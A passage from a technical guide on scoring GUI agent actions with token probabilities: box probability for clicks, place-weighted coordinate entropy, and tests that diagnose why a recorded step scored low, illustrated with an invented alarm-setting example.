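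A compromise is to average over short windows and keep the worst ones. For text-only reasoning, *GUT* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) averages token uncertainty over sliding windows, then takes the mean of the most uncertain windows, or of those at the start or end of a reasoning step, because a plain average over the step misses local uncertainty. With windows of three tokens, the worst window scores −1.74 for model A and −0.76 for model B. This rule suits recorded reasoning, which has no fields to separate. For an action, summing the log-probabilities within each field shows directly that model A's problem is the x-coordinate.

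### Averaging probabilities

One can also average the token probabilities instead of their logarithms. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) does this to train text-only models to reason. The model writes its own reasoning, the training code replaces the model's answer with the reference answer, and the average probability of the reference tokens becomes the reward.

Yu and colleagues chose the average because a single token can change a product too much. In their example, the token probabilities (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9) differ only in the first token, which might just be an unexpected synonym. The products, 0.0063 and 0.0315, differ by a factor of five, while the averages are 0.54 and 0.55. When they trained with the sequence likelihood instead of the average, the score on TheoremQA, a set of university-level science questions, fell from 55.4 to 33.5.

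Later experiments suggest that much of this failure comes from long answers. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) compared such rewards on other text-only models. On short mathematical answers, the plain probability of the answer worked about as well as the average token probability. A small Llama model scored 44.2% on the MATH benchmark with the first and 44.0% with the second. On long answers, the plain probability was so close to zero that the model learned nothing from it. Only log-probability rewards worked in every setting, and summing the log-probability over tokens worked about as well as averaging it.

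The tolerance that Yu and colleagues wanted is a drawback for finding faulty steps, because a single wrong digit can make a step faulty. In the click example, the average token probability is 0.80 for model A and 0.86 for model B. With 210 tokens of reasoning before the click, no single token could change the average by more than 0.004. The method is more useful for scoring the recorded reasoning itself, where an unexpected synonym does no harm.

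The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a more selective method, Direct Reasoning Optimization. It weights each reference token by how much its probability varies across different samples of the model's reasoning. For GUI actions, this should give syntax tokens almost no weight without parsing the action, but it requires sampling the reasoning several times for each step.

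### Why an exact coordinate is the wrong target

Clicks remain a problem even after separating the fields, because the recorded coordinate is only one of many that would have worked. *ReGUIDE* (2025), a method for training agents to locate screen elements, accepts any point in the target region as correct, since all of them trigger the same behaviour. *GUI-Actor* (2025) describes a single click point as potentially ambiguous and trains on the whole target box.

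An agent that spread its clicks evenly over the 40 by 40 pixels of the button would never miss. But each of the 1,600 points would have a probability of 1/1,600, so whichever one the annotator pressed would have a log-probability of −7.38. Model A, which would miss about nineteen times out of twenty, gives the six recorded digits almost the same total, −7.39.

Larger buttons make the distortion worse. An agent that spreads its probability evenly over a 400 by 100 pixel button gives each point a log-probability of −10.6, even though the button is easier to hit. An agent that always presses the exact centre also never misses, but it gives a very low probability to a recorded click five pixels away. The log-probability of an exact coordinate therefore depends heavily on whether the agent aims at the same pixel as the annotator, which doesn't matter for the task.

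### The probability of hitting the target box

The better quantity is the total probability of all the coordinates in the target box:

P(box) = Σₓ p(x) · P(y₁ ≤ Y ≤ y₂ | x), summed over x from x₁ to x₂

Here x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂ are the edges of the box, p(x) is the probability that the model writes x after the recorded action type, and Y is the vertical coordinate it writes next. The agent with the even spread correctly gets a probability of 1 and a log-probability of 0.

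There is no need to score all 1,600 points separately, because digits narrow a number down in stages. In *Hi-Token* (2026), a coordinate format built on this idea, the x-coordinate 478 begins with a token for 400 to 499, continues with one for 470 to 479 and ends with one for 478. Ordinary digits work in the same way, so the probability of a first digit 4 is the probability of all three-digit numbers from 400 to 499. For our button,

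P(420 ≤ X ≤ 459) = p(4) · [p(2 | 4) + p(3 | 4) + p(4 | 4) + p(5 | 4)]

This calculation needs only the model's distributions at the first two digits, so the units digit doesn't affect the result. If the four tens digits have a combined probability of 0.99, the result is 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.050 for model A and 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.941 for model B.

Most boxes don't start and end at round numbers. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, give an exact method for any interval, which they use to train text-only models on measurements known only to lie in a range. In their example, the interval from 237 to 684, they add up four groups:

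- the two endpoints, 237 and 684
- all numbers starting with 3, 4 or 5
- the rest of the 200s above 237, made up of 238, 239 and everything starting with 24 to 29
- the rest of the 600s below 684, made up of everything starting with 60 to 67 and the numbers 680 to 683

This covers 448 numbers, but the calculation needs only the model's next-digit distributions along the two endpoints, which teacher forcing supplies. Yan and colleagues add up the groups' probabilities on a logarithmic scale. Subtracting one cumulative probability from another would be simpler, but rounding can erase small results, which are the ones that matter when looking for failures.

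A click has two coordinates, and the distribution of y depends on the x that precedes it. An exact answer therefore requires the y distribution after each of the 40 possible values of x. Software that reuses the processed prompt can run these 40 short continuations with modest compute. An approximation that needs less compute uses only the y distribution after the recorded x. It should be close when the model's choice of y hardly changes across the width of the button, which is worth checking on a sample of steps. If y falls inside the box with probability 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931 for each of the 40 values of x, the box has a probability of 0.046 under model A and 0.876 under model B, or −3.08 and −0.13 as logarithms.

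When numbers can differ in length, the score must include the token that ends the number. Yan and colleagues pad all numbers to the same width, but many agents write 85 rather than 085, so a first digit of 8 could lead to 8, 85 or 850. *LLM Processes* (2024), which extracts numerical predictions from language models, solves this by including an end token after every number, so that the probability of 12 no longer includes that of 120. In a click, the comma or bracket after the coordinate marks the end. When a comma follows, the probability of 85 is p(8) · p(5 | 8) · p(comma | 85).

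If a hosted API returns only the most likely tokens, some digits may be missing. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), a text-only study, rebuilds the probabilities of numerical answers from such lists. It sums the probabilities of all visible valid answers and flags any case where the total is below 0.90. The same check is easy to apply to coordinate digits.

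When token probabilities are unavailable, we can sample the agent's response to the same step many times at temperature 1 and count how many clicks land in the recorded box. *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025) and *SafeGround* (2026) also sample repeated clicks, but they use the spread of the clicks as a sign of the agent's confidence, which requires no recorded box. Counting hits has an advantage for agents that reason before acting, because each sample includes its own reasoning and no recorded text is needed. The count also includes any responses in which the agent chooses an action other than a click.

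However, estimating the probability from samples loses precision. If the true probability is 0.5, the standard error is 0.16 with ten samples and 0.05 with a hundred. Low probabilities are even harder to estimate. Model A would produce no hits in 62% of sets of ten clicks, and those sets could not distinguish a probability of 0.05 from one of 0.005.

Some agents select image regions instead of writing coordinates as digits, which makes the sum simpler. *Recurrent Latent Visual Search for GUI Grounding* (2026) adds up the probability on all image patches of an element and trains the model to keep enough of it on the target. In the paper's comparison, this worked better than prescribing how to distribute the probability over individual patches.

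All of this requires a box around the click target. In AndroidControl, the accessibility tree can supply one, for example the bounds of the smallest clickable element that contains the recorded tap. Without a tree, a fixed-size square around the recorded click is a cruder substitute, because it is too large for small icons and too small for wide buttons.

### Place-Aware Coordinate Entropy

A live agent has no recording and therefore no target box, but the different importance of the digits can still improve a score of its own click. Li, Wu and Meng call their method *Place-Aware Coordinate Entropy* (PACE). It takes the entropy H at each coordinate digit and weights it by the digit's place value v, which is 100 for hundreds, 10 for tens and 1 for units:

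PACE = −Σₖ vₖ H(pₖ) / Σₖ vₖ

The sum runs over the digits of both coordinates, and pₖ is the model's distribution at digit k. Because of the minus sign, higher values mean more confidence. The hundreds digits get 90% of the weight, the tens 9% and the units 1%. The calculation uses only the distributions the model produces while writing its click, so it needs no extra model run.

Two clicks by the agent EvoCUA-8B in the statistics program Stata show the effect. In a correct click, the entropy was 2.29 for the units digit, almost an even choice among ten digits, and 0.19 for the hundreds digit. In a wrong click, it was 0.27 for the units digit and 2.06 for the hundreds digit. Equal weights rank the correct click as more uncertain than the wrong one (1.41 against 0.92), whereas place weights correctly rank it as less uncertain (0.35 against 1.90).

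Li, Wu and Meng compared PACE with twelve other scores of the agents' own clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro. The AUROCs below are for the scores that differ mainly in how they combine tokens.

| Score | EvoCUA-8B | MAI-UI-8B | UGround-V1-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum over the response | 0.726 | 0.643 | 0.761 |
| Mean probability over the response | 0.764 | 0.723 | 0.816 |
| Mean entropy over the response | 0.763 | 0.769 | 0.847 |
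| Mean probability, digits only | 0.837 | 0.728 | 0.850 |
| Mean entropy, digits only | 0.847 | 0.759 | 0.876 |
| PACE | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.900 |

The minimum did worst for all three agents, as one would expect if the lowest-scoring token is often a units digit, where an error matters little. Restricting the entropy to the coordinate digits raised the average AUROC by 0.034, although it slightly lowered the result for MAI-UI-8B. Place weights added another 0.022. For EvoCUA-8B that gain was only 0.010, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.026, so it could be chance. Blocking the least confident 30% of that agent's clicks would stop 56.1% of its wrong clicks with PACE and 55.9% with equal weights, but on ScreenSpot-v2 the figures are 72.2% and 59.5%.

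The lower digits still carry information. PACE does best when the agent's click is far from the target, but for misses of less than 50 pixels, equal weights did better for two of the three agents. Among 619 examples in which EvoCUA-8B had the right hundreds digits, the entropy of the tens digit alone separated hits from misses better (0.812) than the entropy of the hundreds digit (0.746).

Place weights also overstate uncertainty at the boundaries between hundreds. When an agent splits its probability evenly between x = 399 and x = 400, its uncertainty covers one pixel, but PACE counts it as 100 pixels because the hundreds digit is split between 3 and 4. A 40-pixel-wide button spans such a boundary in 39% of its possible positions. The box probability avoids this problem because it adds up the probabilities of the coordinates on both sides.

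The method also requires digits with a fixed meaning. Place weights slightly lowered the AUROC on both benchmarks for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which writes pixel coordinates that depend on the screen's resolution. Place weights raised the AUROC by 0.020 when UI-TARS-1.5 wrote four-digit coordinates for 4,916 AndroidControl clicks on a 924 by 2,100 screen. Leaving out the thousands digit, which barely varies on a screen of that size, increased the gain to 0.061. Li, Wu and Meng recommend equal weights for formats without a stable place value.

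You can apply the same weights to the log-probabilities of a recorded click when there is no target box. In the 16-token example, the weighted mean over the six digits is −1.41 for model A and −0.08 for model B, a much clearer contrast than the plain mean gave. But the published tests concern the entropy of the agents' own clicks, so they don't show how well this variant works.

### The Peak Sharpness Score

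Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) made an earlier attempt to use the numerical order of digits with their *Peak Sharpness Score*, in *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*. They look at the digit that largely determines each coordinate, such as the 7 in 0.71. If a model scores 6 highest, they expect fairly high scores for 5 and 7 and low scores for 1 and 9, because neighbouring digits correspond to neighbouring places on the screen. An irregular pattern would suggest confusion.

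The score uses the model's ten values, v₀ to v₉, for the digits 0 to 9. It takes the average slope from v₀ up to the highest value, m, and from m down to v₉. It then averages the steepness of the two slopes, weighted by their lengths, and multiplies the result by m and a constant of 4.5.

An average slope depends only on its two ends, however, because all the intermediate values cancel. For a peak at any digit from 1 to 8, the whole formula simplifies to

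PSS = m · (m − (v₀ + v₉) / 2)

The score therefore does not measure the smoothness it was meant to capture. Tao and colleagues define it on logits, but their average scores lie between 0.25 and 0.66, which suggests that they rescaled the values, perhaps to probabilities. If a model gives the digit 6 a probability of 0.6, the score is 0.36 whether the remaining probability is on 5 and 7 or on 2 and 8. It changes only if some of the remainder is on 0 or 9.

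The score then mainly measures how high the peak is, which has some value. On ScreenSpot, an earlier benchmark in the same series, the agent UGround-V1-2B's own clicks had an average score of 0.52 when correct, 0.43 when slightly off target and 0.25 when wrong in some other way. The standard deviations were between 0.24 and 0.30, so the groups overlap a great deal. For the general-purpose model Qwen2-VL-7B, the three averages were almost the same, at 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32. Tao and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between correct clicks and near misses. Perplexity showed a similar pattern in their test with icons on a desktop background, rising from 1.12 for correct clicks to 1.17 for near misses and 1.30 for clicks near the wrong icon.

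The comparison by Li, Wu and Meng includes a score labelled PSS, but that score is the gap between the two highest logits. Its AUROCs of 0.826, 0.718 and 0.824 are therefore not results for the formula above.

### A default score

For recorded responses, a sensible default is the log-probability that the agent would do what the recording did, in any wording or at any pixel that has the same effect:

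step score = log p(action type) + log p(equivalent arguments | action type)

For a click, the second term is the logarithm of the box probability, which is −3.13 for model A (a 4% chance) and −0.18 for model B (83%). For a scroll, it is the logarithm of the direction's total probability, summed over distances that make no practical difference. An action without arguments, such as pressing the back button, has only the first term. For typed text, the second term covers the complete text, including the closing quotation mark. If "6:30" and "06:30" would both set the alarm, we score each separately and add their probabilities.

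It is best to save the individual terms along with the total, because a step whose action type scores low needs a different explanation from one whose target scores low. Syntax tokens stay out of the score, but a low log-probability on one of them is a useful warning that the recording is not in the agent's format. Recorded reasoning gets a separate score, and a mean or a worst window is adequate for it. The default score counts only the recorded target, so a step with several valid actions can score low even when the agent is not at fault.

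For an agent's own clicks, PACE is a reasonable choice when coordinates are on a fixed scale and each digit is a separate token. Otherwise, coordinate entropy with equal weights is reasonable. Even summing and averaging the token log-probabilities of a click can give noticeably different results. In the benchmark by Kumar and colleagues, the summed log-probability reached an AUROC of 0.873 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, while perplexity, which uses the mean, reached 0.837.

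The default puts all action types on the same scale, since a score of −3 always means a probability of about 5%. But the same score can be more remarkable for one action type than for another. Twelve typed tokens with a probability of 0.8 each add up to −2.68, although none of them is surprising, while a click with that score is on a button the agent would rarely press. Dividing by the number of tokens would bring back the dilution described above.

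A better way to compare steps of different types is to rank each step among steps of its own type and use the percentile. Suppose a typed search query scores −2.5 and a click scores −1.5. If half of the agent's typing steps score below −2.5 but only 4% of its clicks score below −1.5, the click is the one to check first. The reference steps should come from the same agent, in the same response format, on tasks outside its training data. Thirty steps give only a rough percentile, so it is best to merge rare types, such as long presses, with a similar type.

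Percentiles can also hide a general weakness. If an agent handles all typing badly, its typical typing step still lands near the fiftieth percentile and looks normal. Comparing the median raw score of each action type before ranking reveals the weakness.

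## Working out why a recorded response scored low

A low step score shows that the agent was unlikely to produce the recorded response, but not why. At step 4 of the alarm task, the recorded press of "Weekdays" had a probability of 0.04. Any of these causes could produce such a number:

- The policy favours a wrong action, such as pressing "Every day".
- It favours another valid action, such as pressing "Custom" and ticking five days.
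- It would do the same thing in other words or in another format.
- It misreads the screen and takes one button for another.
- The history lacks something the agent needs, such as a price from an earlier screen.
- The recorded reasoning is foreign to the agent, so the action follows text that the agent would not have written.
- The recording is wrong.

Further training on the recorded step would help with the first cause, but would teach the agent the annotator's mistake if the recording is wrong.

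### One recorded action, several valid ones

Yang and colleagues give partial verifiability a formal definition. Let A*(s) be the set of actions that correctly advance the task from state s, and let ã(s) be the one action that the demonstration contains. Checking an action a against the recording gives

r(s, a) = 1 if a = ã(s), and 0 otherwise.

This check is partially verifiable if a result of 1 guarantees that a is in A*(s), while a result of 0 does not guarantee that a is outside it. The agent's probability of doing something valid therefore has two parts:

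π(A*(s) | s) = π(ã(s) | s) + η(s)

Here π is the agent's policy, and η(s), the *off-demo validity mass*, is the total probability of valid actions that nobody recorded. The step score measures only the probability of the recorded action. At step 4, adding the 0.06 for "Custom" to the 0.04 for "Weekdays" gives the agent a 0.10 probability of doing something valid, so the step still looks bad. If the agent had put the remaining 0.90 on "Custom" instead, the recorded action would have scored just as low even though nothing was wrong.

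Someone has to decide which actions belong in A*(s), and the screen doesn't always show enough to decide. For example, an agent could press "Every day", untick Saturday and Sunday, and end up with the right alarm. Whether the first press was an error depends on what the agent does next, which the recording cannot show.

The definition also assumes that the recorded action is valid, but often it is not. Yang and colleagues estimate that errors in action types and coordinates affect roughly 20% of AndroidControl. Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, estimate about 30%, but they also count unclear instructions and tasks with several valid actions. They ran three strong agents and marked every task that all three failed. A language model then identified a cause for each failure and proposed corrections, and human experts checked a large random sample of these. On the corrected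 benchmark, the success rate of Qwen3-VL-235B rose by about 15 points to 76.5%. Part of that gain comes from accepting any click inside the target box. The rest is probably somewhat inflated, because Qwen3-VL-235B was one of the three agents, so the corrections only affected tasks that it had failed.

Wrong recordings are concentrated among low-scoring steps. Suppose 20% of recordings are wrong, and 90% of the wrong ones score low, compared with 15% of the correct ones. Wrong recordings then make up 60% of low-scoring steps (0.18 out of 0.30). So before testing the model, it makes sense to draw the recorded coordinate on the screenshot and check that the next recorded screen shows the expected result. For large collections, Yang and colleagues automate part of this check. They ask a vision-language model for a bounding box around the described target, and discard the step if the recorded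 point lies outside it.

### The likeliest alternative and the entropy

The next two tests use the forward pass that produced the score. The first is to find the earliest position where the model ranks another token above the recorded one, let the model continue from there, and read the action it writes. At step 4 the model replaces the 6 with a 2 and completes the number as 210, which is "Every day". This test often explains the low score, because the alternative is the same action in another notation or an equally good route.

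The second test is to look at the entropy at that same token. Together with the recorded token's probability, it gives four cases.

| | Low entropy | High entropy |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded token probable** | Agreement | The recorded token leads, but the model has other options |
| **Recorded token improbable** | Confidently different: the model concentrates on another token | Undecided: the model spreads its probability over many tokens |

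Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, call the tokens in the confidently different cell "confident conflicts". Working with text-only models, they found a cluster of these tokens in training text from outside sources but almost none in the models' own output, where tokens tended to have either high probability or high entropy. A confident conflict does not show whether the model or the training text is right. In their example, the training text calls a ball a "truncated icosahedron", and the model's preference for "ball" is not really a mistake.

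To find conflicts, Diao and colleagues took the tokens in the lowest 15% on both measures. Their training method uses a continuous version, which divides the entropy over the 20 most likely tokens by ln 20 (about 3.0) to give a value from 0 to 1. For step 4, this is 0.39 / 3.0 = 0.13. The calculation also works with a hosted API that returns 20 alternatives.

The undecided cell contains many harmless tokens, especially in recorded reasoning. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*, give the example of "essentially", which "basically" could replace without loss. Any one of several synonyms has a low probability, so they compare the rank R of the target token with the rank E[R] that a token drawn from the model's distribution would have on average:

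I = 2^(f(R) − f(E[R])), where f(x) = 1 / log₂(x + 1)

A value of 1 is neutral, and lower values mean that the target ranks worse than expected. At step 4, the recorded digit has rank 3 and the expected rank is 0.90 × 1 + 0.06 × 2 + 0.04 × 3 = 1.14, which gives I = 0.75. If four synonyms were equally likely and the recording used the one ranked third, the expected rank would be 2.5 and I would be 0.96. The measure is therefore useful for recorded reasoning, because it stays close to 1 for replaceable words. For coordinates, the two-by-two table is enough, as long as the entropy is taken at the first digit where the model and the recording differ.

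An agent may be undecided at a step because several actions are valid, the instruction is unclear or information is missing. Reading the three or four most likely actions usually shows which. Yang and colleagues use a related rule of thumb in training, penalizing mismatches less when few of the agent's sampled actions match the demonstration, because a mismatch is then less likely to be a real error. By this reasoning, a mismatch with the recording is weakest as evidence of an agent error at low-scoring steps.

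### Rescoring in the agent's own format

If the alternative looks like the recorded action in different notation, we can confirm this with one more forward pass. We take the response the agent generates at this step, keep its field names, brackets and spacing, replace its values with the recorded ones, and score the result.

Some mismatches are in the actions themselves, not just their punctuation. Yang and colleagues' action list contains both "Swipe" and "Scroll", and on a touchscreen, swiping up usually has the same effect as scrolling down. Data preparation can also merge two actions into one, as with the taps and text entries in AndroidControl. An agent that treats them as separate would tap the field first, so the recorded "type" action scores low even though the agent is about to do the same thing. Rewriting the syntax won't fix this, so the analyst has to split the recorded step in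 two.

A format problem rarely affects only one step. If rewriting the response restores its score, it is better to convert the whole dataset and rank the steps again than to mark this step as explained.

### Separating the decision from the click

An agent can click the wrong place because it chose the wrong action, or because it chose the right action but failed to find the target on the screen. The easiest way to distinguish these cases is to tell the agent what to do and score the recorded click again. With AndroidControl, we can do this by adding the annotator's short description of the action to the instruction. If the recorded click becomes probable, the agent can find the target but has trouble choosing it.

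Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this is common. On 398 AndroidControl steps with corrected labels, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the right action 54.8% of the time when given only the overall goal and 77.6% when given an instruction for the individual step. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figures were 46.5% and 67.8%.

A fuller test scores the recorded action after the agent's own reasoning, averaged over several samples as described earlier. This takes more computing than the other tests but no manual preparation. If the recorded action is probable after the agent's own reasoning but not after the recorded reasoning, the problem is in the recorded reasoning, which may describe a different button from the one at the recorded coordinates. Yang and colleagues let their language model depart from the annotated action when it wrote the reasoning, and added filters because such mismatches occurred.

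If the recorded action is improbable after the agent's own reasoning, we have to read that reasoning. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, automated this for mobile agents. A second model receives the agent's reasoning, the history and the screenshot, and predicts the action that the reasoning implies. Comparing both the implied action and the agent's actual action with the recorded one gives four outcomes:

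| | Actual action matches the recording | Actual action differs |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning implies the recorded action** | Both right | Execution gap |
| **Reasoning implies another action** | Reasoning gap | Both wrong |

In tests with three families of agents on three datasets, execution gaps were more frequent than reasoning gaps. Larger models had smaller gaps overall, but even the largest had substantial execution gaps. The second model, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, must itself locate the target and may do so wrongly. Dong and colleagues found that its judgements closely matched human labels, but they only used examples where two annotators agreed and neither found the case undecidable. Its accuracy on unclear steps is probably lower.

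Long reasoning can also make clicks less accurate. Yang and colleagues sampled responses to ScreenSpot-v2 tasks and found that the longer a response was, the less often its click hit the target. A badly placed click after long recorded reasoning may therefore be partly due to the length alone. Rescoring the click with the reasoning cut to its last sentence shows whether it is.

### Removing history and adding to it

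According to Dong and colleagues, AgentCPM-GUI gets no history, UI-TARS gets it as a dialogue, and GUI-Owl gets a compressed version. The history test therefore only makes sense for UI-TARS and GUI-Owl, and it should start from the format each agent normally uses.

We first score the recorded action without any history. If the score rises, the history was misleading the agent, perhaps because of its format. The original version of MM-Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, lists earlier actions in a symbolic notation that Yang and colleagues found unrealistic and rewrote in natural language. If the score hardly changes, either the step needs no history or it needs a fact that the history lacks. To find out which, we look for such a fact in the earlier recorded screens and add it to the history as a single line. Suppose an agent has to type the total from a receipt, and its history contains only "opened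 the receipt". If adding "the total is 41.20" makes the recorded text probable, the history lacked that information. A longer history window or better summaries may then fix the problem.

A history can be accurate but omit information needed for the next step. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi et al., 2026) demonstrated this with synthetic pictures of coloured shapes. A model first had to name the quadrant that contained a unique object, such as the only yellow star, and then count the objects of some colour in that quadrant. While the model wrote its second answer, the experimenters cut off its access to the picture. Accuracy hardly changed if the first answer had also listed the colours and shapes in the quadrant, but it fell if the first answer gave only the quadrant. It also fell if the first answer was as long as the full list but gave the shapes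 without their colours, so extra text did not make up for the missing colours.

### Removing the image

The last test asks what the screenshot contributes. We score the same recorded response twice, with and without the image, and subtract:

Δ = log p(y | image) − log p(y | no image)

The rest of the context stays the same, including the recorded tokens that teacher forcing supplies. (The same subtraction can compare two policies, but here there is only one model.) Δ is positive if the image makes the recorded response more probable and negative if it makes the response less probable. Δ is the sum of the per-token differences, which are more informative than the total.

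The second measure compares the whole distributions at one token position. This is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*:

D = Σᵥ p(v | image) · log [p(v | image) / p(v | no image)]

The sum runs over the vocabulary. D is never negative, and it is 0 if the image doesn't change the prediction. It measures how far the image shifts the prediction, regardless of which token was recorded, so it complements Δ much as entropy complements log-probability. A large D with a negative Δ means that the model uses the image and that the image makes the recorded token less likely.

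A cheaper estimate of D needs only two probabilities per token. With r = p(y | no image) / p(y | image), *PEAR* (2026), a training method for multimodal reasoning, uses

v = r − log r − 1

v equals D when averaged over tokens that the model samples itself. Recorded tokens are not sampled this way, so the estimate can be far off for recorded responses. v is also positive whether the image helps or hurts, so it can't distinguish the two. For recorded responses, it is better to compute D from the full distributions, which a direct forward pass already returns.

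Earlier screenshots in the history complicate the test. On a form, the previous screenshot often shows the same buttons as the current one, so removing only the current one may change little. Removing every screenshot measures the total contribution of vision, while removing only the latest measures what the agent gains from seeing the current screen.

### What studies of visual dependency found

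Researchers have measured this dependency mostly to improve training. They measured it on the models' own responses, usually to mathematics problems or requests for image descriptions, not on recorded GUI actions.

Visual dependency is concentrated in a few tokens. Cho, Park and Park (2026), in *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?*, compared predictions with and without the image for 1,050,423 reasoning tokens in responses to geometry problems. The 33,180 most dependent tokens, or 3.2%, accounted for 74.1% of the total visual dependency. On average, a token in this group had nearly 90 times the dependency of a token outside it. The per-response cutoff of 3% is not a natural boundary, since raising it to 4% would have added 6.0 percentage points to the group's share.

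Cho and colleagues also checked whether these tokens respond to visual facts. They removed the image, supplied facts about the diagram as text, and changed those facts, for instance by changing a length from 10 to 11. This shifted the predictions for the selected tokens more than 17 times as much as the predictions for the other tokens.

If GUI responses are similar, an average over a long response mostly measures tokens that don't depend on the image. In a 250-token response, the six digits of a coordinate make up 2.4% of the tokens. The image test should therefore use the coordinate digits and the words that name the target.

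Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, found the same long-tailed distribution on another set of mathematics problems, with higher values for numbers and geometric terms than for function words. In image descriptions, words for objects actually in the picture had a higher average dependency than words for objects the model made up. Hoche, Brellmann and Franchi (2026), in *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation*, report that correct and confident answers to questions about images relied more on the image than wrong and uncertain ones did.

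Low dependency on the image doesn't show that a single token is wrong. Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens*, measured how much each token's probability changed when heavy noise covered the image. Tokens that barely changed contained most of the invented objects, but also most of the real ones. In one description, the first token of "Nintendo Wii" depended on the image, while the rest of the name followed from the first token. Likewise, once the first letters of a contact's name have been typed, the model can complete the name without the screen. Hoche and colleagues also found that reliance on the image varied with the model's architecture and training, so a threshold from one agent may not suit another.

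High dependency on the image doesn't guarantee that the model perceives it reliably either. *PRPO* (2026) distinguishes dependent tokens with stable predictions from "brittle anchors", whose predictions collapse after minor changes to the image. Both groups contain the same kinds of token, including digits, so dependency alone cannot separate them. For a GUI step, we can shrink the screenshot by a few percent, convert the coordinates if necessary, and score the recorded action again. If the probability moves to another button, the agent is not reading the screen reliably.

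Dependency on the image also falls as a response gets longer. In *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026), the average effect of the image per token fell from 0.39 in the first half of a description to 0.07 in the second half for the model LLaVA, and from 1.13 to 0.41 for Shikra. *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025) found that dependency fell sharply as models reasoned about exam questions, including models with additional reinforcement learning.

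Experiments by Osaka and colleagues explain part of the decline. Cutting off a model's access to the image did less damage once the model had written down the attributes it needed. A small Δ after detailed reasoning may therefore mean only that the reasoning already contains what the model took from the screen. To test the agent's use of the screenshot, we should repeat the comparison without the reasoning.

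### Is a blank screenshot a fair comparison?

A GUI agent never works without a screen, so removing the image gives it input it wasn't trained on, and some of the change in its predictions may be a reaction to that strange input. A white screenshot also looks like a page that is still loading, so the agent may raise the probability of a "wait" action. The recorded click then loses probability for a reason unrelated to its target.

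Researchers have dealt with this in different ways. Shen and colleagues use noise at step 900 on a scale of 1,000, so the model still receives a faint trace of the picture. Osaka and colleagues leave the image in place and block the model's attention to it from chosen positions in the text. This avoids giving the model a strange picture, but it may not block image information that has already passed into other parts of the text. When their model answered without reasoning, blocking attention from the answer alone did not reduce accuracy, but blocking it from the question did. They therefore warn that a model may be using the image even if blocking attention to it does not reduce accuracy.

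For screens, three precautions remove most of the difficulty. The first is to compare only the coordinate digits. Teacher forcing has already supplied "click" by then, so a preference for waiting no longer affects the comparison. The second is to run the same test on about thirty steps that scored well, because a Δ is unusual only if it differs from theirs. The third is to change less of the picture, so that the screen still looks ordinary. We can paint over the target button and compare the result with painting over an equally large area elsewhere. We can also swap the labels of two buttons. These changes show which part of the screen the agent relied on.

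### The alarm step, tested

Step 4 has already been through the first tests. The alternative is "Every day", and the agent does something valid with probability 0.10. The low entropy puts the step in the "confidently different" cell. The recording is correct, because the coordinate is on the "Weekdays" button and the next recorded screen shows five ticked days. The format doesn't explain the low score either, because the model predicts every token except the first digit easily. The results below are invented, like the rest of the example.

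| Test | Probability of the recorded click |
|---|---|
| Original score, no reasoning | 0.04 |
| With the recorded reasoning ("so I choose Weekdays") | 0.93 |
| With the agent's own reasoning, average of eight samples | 0.135 |
| Without history | 0.05 |

The agent finds the button easily once the text names it, so grounding works. In seven of the eight samples, the agent reasons, "The alarm should repeat, so I choose Every day", and the recorded click then has a probability of 0.02. In the other sample, the reasoning mentions weekdays and the probability is 0.94. History makes little difference. Nothing is missing from the context, because the instruction includes the word "weekdays".

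Without the screenshot, the model gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.10 as the first digit. For the recorded 6, Δ is log 0.04 − log 0.10 = −0.92, so the screenshot makes the recorded digit less probable. The KL divergence is 1.91, so the model clearly uses the screenshot. The negative Δ would not be visible in the sum over the x-coordinate, which is +3.7, because the digits 4 and 0 each add about 2.3. Their probabilities are close to 1 with the screenshot and 0.10 without it.

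The agent might still be pressing the leftmost button whatever its label. To test this, we swap the labels "Every day" and "Weekdays" in the screenshot, and the first digit 6 now gets a probability of 0.91. The agent follows the label, so it reads the screen correctly.

The policy favours a wrong action because it treats a request for a weekday alarm as a request for any repeating alarm. Training on examples in which the instruction limits the days might help, but more grounding data would not.

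| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The top alternative reaches the same goal by another route | Another valid action |
| Low entropy and a wrong alternative; the score recovers when the text names the target, but not after the agent's own reasoning | The policy favours a wrong action |
| High entropy, with several sensible actions among the likeliest | Several valid actions or an unclear instruction |
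| The score recovers after rewriting the response in the agent's format | Other wording or format |
| The agent's reasoning names the right target, but the click goes elsewhere or moves after small changes to the screenshot | Misread screen or weak grounding |
| Without reasoning, removing the screenshots hardly changes the first coordinate digit | The agent is not using the screen |
| The score jumps after adding one fact from an earlier screen | Information missing from the history |
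| The score rises after removing the history | Misleading history or an unfamiliar history format |
| The action is probable after the agent's own reasoning but not after the recorded reasoning | Foreign or mismatched recorded reasoning |
| The recorded point misses every plausible target, or the next screen does not fit the action | Wrong recording |

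## Testing whether low probability marks wrong clicks

At step 4 of the alarm task, the agent pressed the wrong button with a log-probability of −0.11. If most errors had probabilities this high, the probability of an agent's own response would not help detect them. Researchers have tested whether single clicks outside the target box tend to have lower probabilities than clicks inside it.

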